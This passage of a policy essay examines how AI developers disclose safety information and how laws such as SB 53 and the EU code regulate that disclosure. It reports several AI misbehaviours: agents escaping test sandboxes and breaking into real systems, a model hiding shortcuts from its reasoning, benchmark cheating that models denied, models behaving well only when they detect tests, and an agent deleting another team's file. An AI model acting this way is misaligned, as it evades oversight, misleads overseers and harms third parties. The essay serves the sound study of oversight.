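- how the developer trained the model and how it monitors it
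- incidents, including those that happen after release.

Developers spread this information over three kinds of document:

| Document | When it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | In advance, with later revisions | Which dangers the developer will test for, and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold |
| System card | With a new model | What the tests found and which safeguards the model has |
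| Risk report | Every few months | The combined risk from the developer's models, including those it uses only internally |

Google calls its system cards model cards. Its 2025 card for a model called Deep Think shows how a developer can use a card to report results under its framework. According to The Decoder, Google found that the model might have reached an "early warning" threshold, meaning that it could significantly help people with few resources build weapons of mass destruction. Google was still studying the risk but had already added safeguards.

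A risk report can show whether such safeguards work in practice, including failures that happen too late to appear in a system card written on release day. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that these filters had not run on some conversations with its contractors for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

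Risk reports are the newest of the three. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

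In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety tests of their significant new models. The promise applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then available.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025 METR had counted 12 published frameworks, so some of the 20 companies had missed the deadline. They faced no penalty because neither set of promises included one.

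Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how much AI developers' safety promises left to their own discretion. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 but published no model card for about three weeks. It said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The card was also general in places, describing the training data as a diverse collection of public web documents, code, images, audio and video.

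OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may have been consistent with its promise to the White House, since OpenAI already had more capable models. Google's explanation that its model was "experimental" is weaker, because anyone could use the model and the label did not make it safer. In both cases, the company classified its own product, and nobody had the authority to overrule it.

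### Three sets of rules

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law to make such reports compulsory for frontier developers. New York followed with the RAISE Act. In Europe, the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice explains how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the AI Act. In outline:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Safety and Security chapter |
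|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above the same two thresholds | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
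| Who receives more | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office, which gets the full documents |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
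| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the EU code, and Meta refused to sign any of it, though the AI Act still binds both companies.

SB 53 would probably have changed the outcome for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it requires the report no later than the day a developer deploys the model. But the law does not count a release as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company could still argue that an "experimental" release is exempt. For GPT-4.1, outsiders can't tell whether SB 53 would have required a report, because OpenAI has not published how much computing it used.

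The American laws rely mostly on what developers write about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. Verification is still weak. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a survey of Californian law, notes that nothing requires AI companies to undergo an audit. A separate law provides for government-approved auditors that companies may hire, but the approval criteria are not due until May 2027. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification.

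The EU chapter comes closer to outside checking. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified ones. However, the public sees less of the results, as with the EU's Model Documentation Form.

Employees can sometimes expose a false report when nobody outside the company can. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protection. The main protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices that a safeguard is switched off may have to rely on more general laws.

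### Incidents that SB 53 missed

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)). SB 53, California's safety-reporting law, did not apply to the incident, and the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake (Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026)).

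The gap comes from the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control or the theft of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category requires no harm, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model can therefore break into a stranger's computers without its developer having to report it.

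On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the testing partner had misconfigured the environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth case in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

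The first count appears to have been an honest mistake, which Anthropic corrected only because it was preparing to show its records to someone outside the company. A company that never expects outsiders to read its records has less reason to check them.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in its system cards. Those disclosures were apparently correct, but even the company that wrote them had not acted on them well enough to keep its test environments sealed.

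### How the rules are working

It is too early to say whether the penalties deter anyone. As of early December 2026, no enforcement action under SB 53 appears to be public. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, and the European Commission gained the power to fine frontier developers only four months ago.

At least one developer has been publicly accused of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Only California's attorney general can bring a case, so the Midas Project could do little more than publish its argument.

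The dispute depended on the wording of a document OpenAI had written. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to test every model before its staff use it, and another promises to test models "where appropriate". If both skip a test, only the first has clearly broken the law.

Anthropic now has two frameworks, its older Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". Nathan Calvin, an AI-policy advocate, criticised the compliance framework as weaker and wrote that it contained no binding rules on the company's internal use of models. He also objected that the latest Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz,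 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

A company can reasonably want flexibility when the technology changes every few months. But under this arrangement, the promises a regulator can enforce may be weaker than the ones the company is best known for.

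### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models up to 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment here means a model has aims or habits its developer did not intend, and the main worry is that a model might hide them.

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a chain of eight claims. In simplified form, the central ones are:

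1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is unlikely to do much harm either.
5. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it in most cases.

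Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, that reason weakens with each more capable release. Good training is a more reassuring reason because it may also make the next model safe.

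METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A clean result is weak evidence of safety if the tests miss most misaligned models, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and that Anthropic's tests would catch half of such models and never flag a sound one. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If the tests would catch only one misaligned model in ten, a clean result lowers it only to about 9 per cent.

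Tests may miss misalignment if a model recognises them and behaves well until they are over. This was METR's (2026) main doubt in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. Anthropic also lists it as a limitation in its August report, conceding that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

The reviewers saw an internal version of the report with examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in it was true.

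The review also has limits. METR describes it as relatively lightweight, and relied only on the internal report without testing the models or inspecting the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had found a similar problem in Anthropic's February report, in a section on whether AI could take over research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. The section drew partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that a reader of the published report could hardly have found.

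By November, METR and Anthropic disagreed more about the risks from automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Google's accidental penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deception. This works only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. If training punishes a model for mentioning a shortcut, the model may learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

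Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Somebody who relied on the written reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts.

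Probably no current rule would have required Google to publish this. SB 53 requires a summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, and a mistake in training is not such an assessment. The mistake is not clearly a critical safety incident either, because leaving a shortcut out of some reasoning falls far short of materially increasing catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act has similar terms and is not yet in force.

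The EU chapter comes nearest, because it requires a developer to tell the AI Office how it trained a model and why it considers the risks acceptable. If Google's case for releasing a model depended on reading the model's reasoning, Google would find it hard to leave out a training penalty that made that reasoning less informative. But the duty applies to models that reach the market, so it might not cover an experimental run. The public also might not learn about the problem.

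SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could apply to a company that promoted a model's reasoning as a reliable safeguard while it knew about such a result, but it would not apply to a company that made no claim about the reasoning.

Nobody outside Google was likely to find out about the accident, so the decision rule for disclosure would predict silence. Google may have published it because it supported a policy the company already had, which made it easier to admit than most lapses. Google gave the case as a reason for not penalising what models write in their reasoning. The disclosure is still valuable, because other developers can make the same mistake and would see only the encouraging 61 per cent if they didn't look for the rest.

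Anthropic's August report contains comparable admissions. The table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists sections on exposing models' reasoning to pressure from grading, training a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, and running unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Two of the largest developers have now reported that grading affected reasoning they wanted to keep honest. It is unknown whether other developers have had the same problem, and the lack of reports from them is weak evidence either way.

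### Measuring from outside

Outsiders can test a released model without asking its developer for a report. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

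| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

System cards rarely allow such a comparison, because each developer chooses its own tests. The large differences in the table are probably real, but the small ones may not be. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 percentage points, which would be enough to explain the gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's.

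In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument that cheating on mundane tasks may be a warning of something worse. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Outside tests can also correct what a developer reports. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a cybersecurity benchmark and audited the records of 1,518 attempts. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Excluding the passes that involved cheating, the success rate was 26.1 per cent. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had reported near-perfect scores on another cybersecurity benchmark without checking for cheating.

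Such an error overstates one danger by making a model look more skilled at hacking than it is. It also hides the cheating, which may be the more useful finding. Asking the models is not a reliable way to detect cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

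The institute has also found more serious behaviour. In 9 of its 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. The institute, an outside body, set the timetable by publishing its findings in August 2026, and the company had to respond. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report.

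But outsiders mostly see finished products, so Gray Swan could not have discovered Google's training accident, the gap in Anthropic's weapons filters or anything about models that a company uses only internally. Its own tests are hard to check because it keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Gray Swan also sells AI security services, which the tracker helps publicize.

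A middle course is to let outsiders assess the risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote the report, so readers got one author's judgement of several developers. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic went further in October, giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools as its own risk team. Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

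Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a real check because it is too small, has close social ties to AI company staff and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. That dependence does seem to give METR less authority than a bank regulator, which the bank can't dismiss. METR had itself acknowledged the social ties, but they have evidently not stopped it from criticising Anthropic publicly in its reviews.

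### The case against fuller disclosure

Security is the most widely accepted reason to withhold information. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone make one, and a list of the gaps in a company's monitoring could help an intruder, or a misaligned model that read it. Security therefore justifies leaving out methods and technical details, but it is a weaker reason to leave out a conclusion, such as the fact that a filter was off for eleven months and is now on.

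Trade secrets are harder to deal with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is commercial, but it could also be about safety, because a faster race leaves everyone less time to be careful. Readers can't judge which it was without seeing the evidence.

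METR responded by disclosing the redactions. It could publish its overall conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. SB 53 takes a similar approach. A developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers then at least know where to be doubtful, and an investigator could later check whether the stated reasons were genuine.

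The third objection is that companies suffer for being candid. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the gap in its weapons filters, which led to a headline about 133 million unfiltered chats. A rival with the same gap and a shorter report would have drawn less attention. If companies learn from this, the next risk report will be vaguer.

The headline was fair, though, since the filters had been off. But the publicity fell only on the company that checked for the problem and disclosed it. Requiring every developer to answer the same question, such as how often each safeguard failed to run, would spread the embarrassment more evenly. Regulators could also treat a lapse more leniently when a company reports it than when someone else finds it. American aviation authorities do this for pilots, who can avoid a penalty for many unintentional violations if they report them within ten days. California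 has taken a small step in this direction by making a voluntary audit relevant, though not conclusive, if someone later sues the company over harm from its AI.
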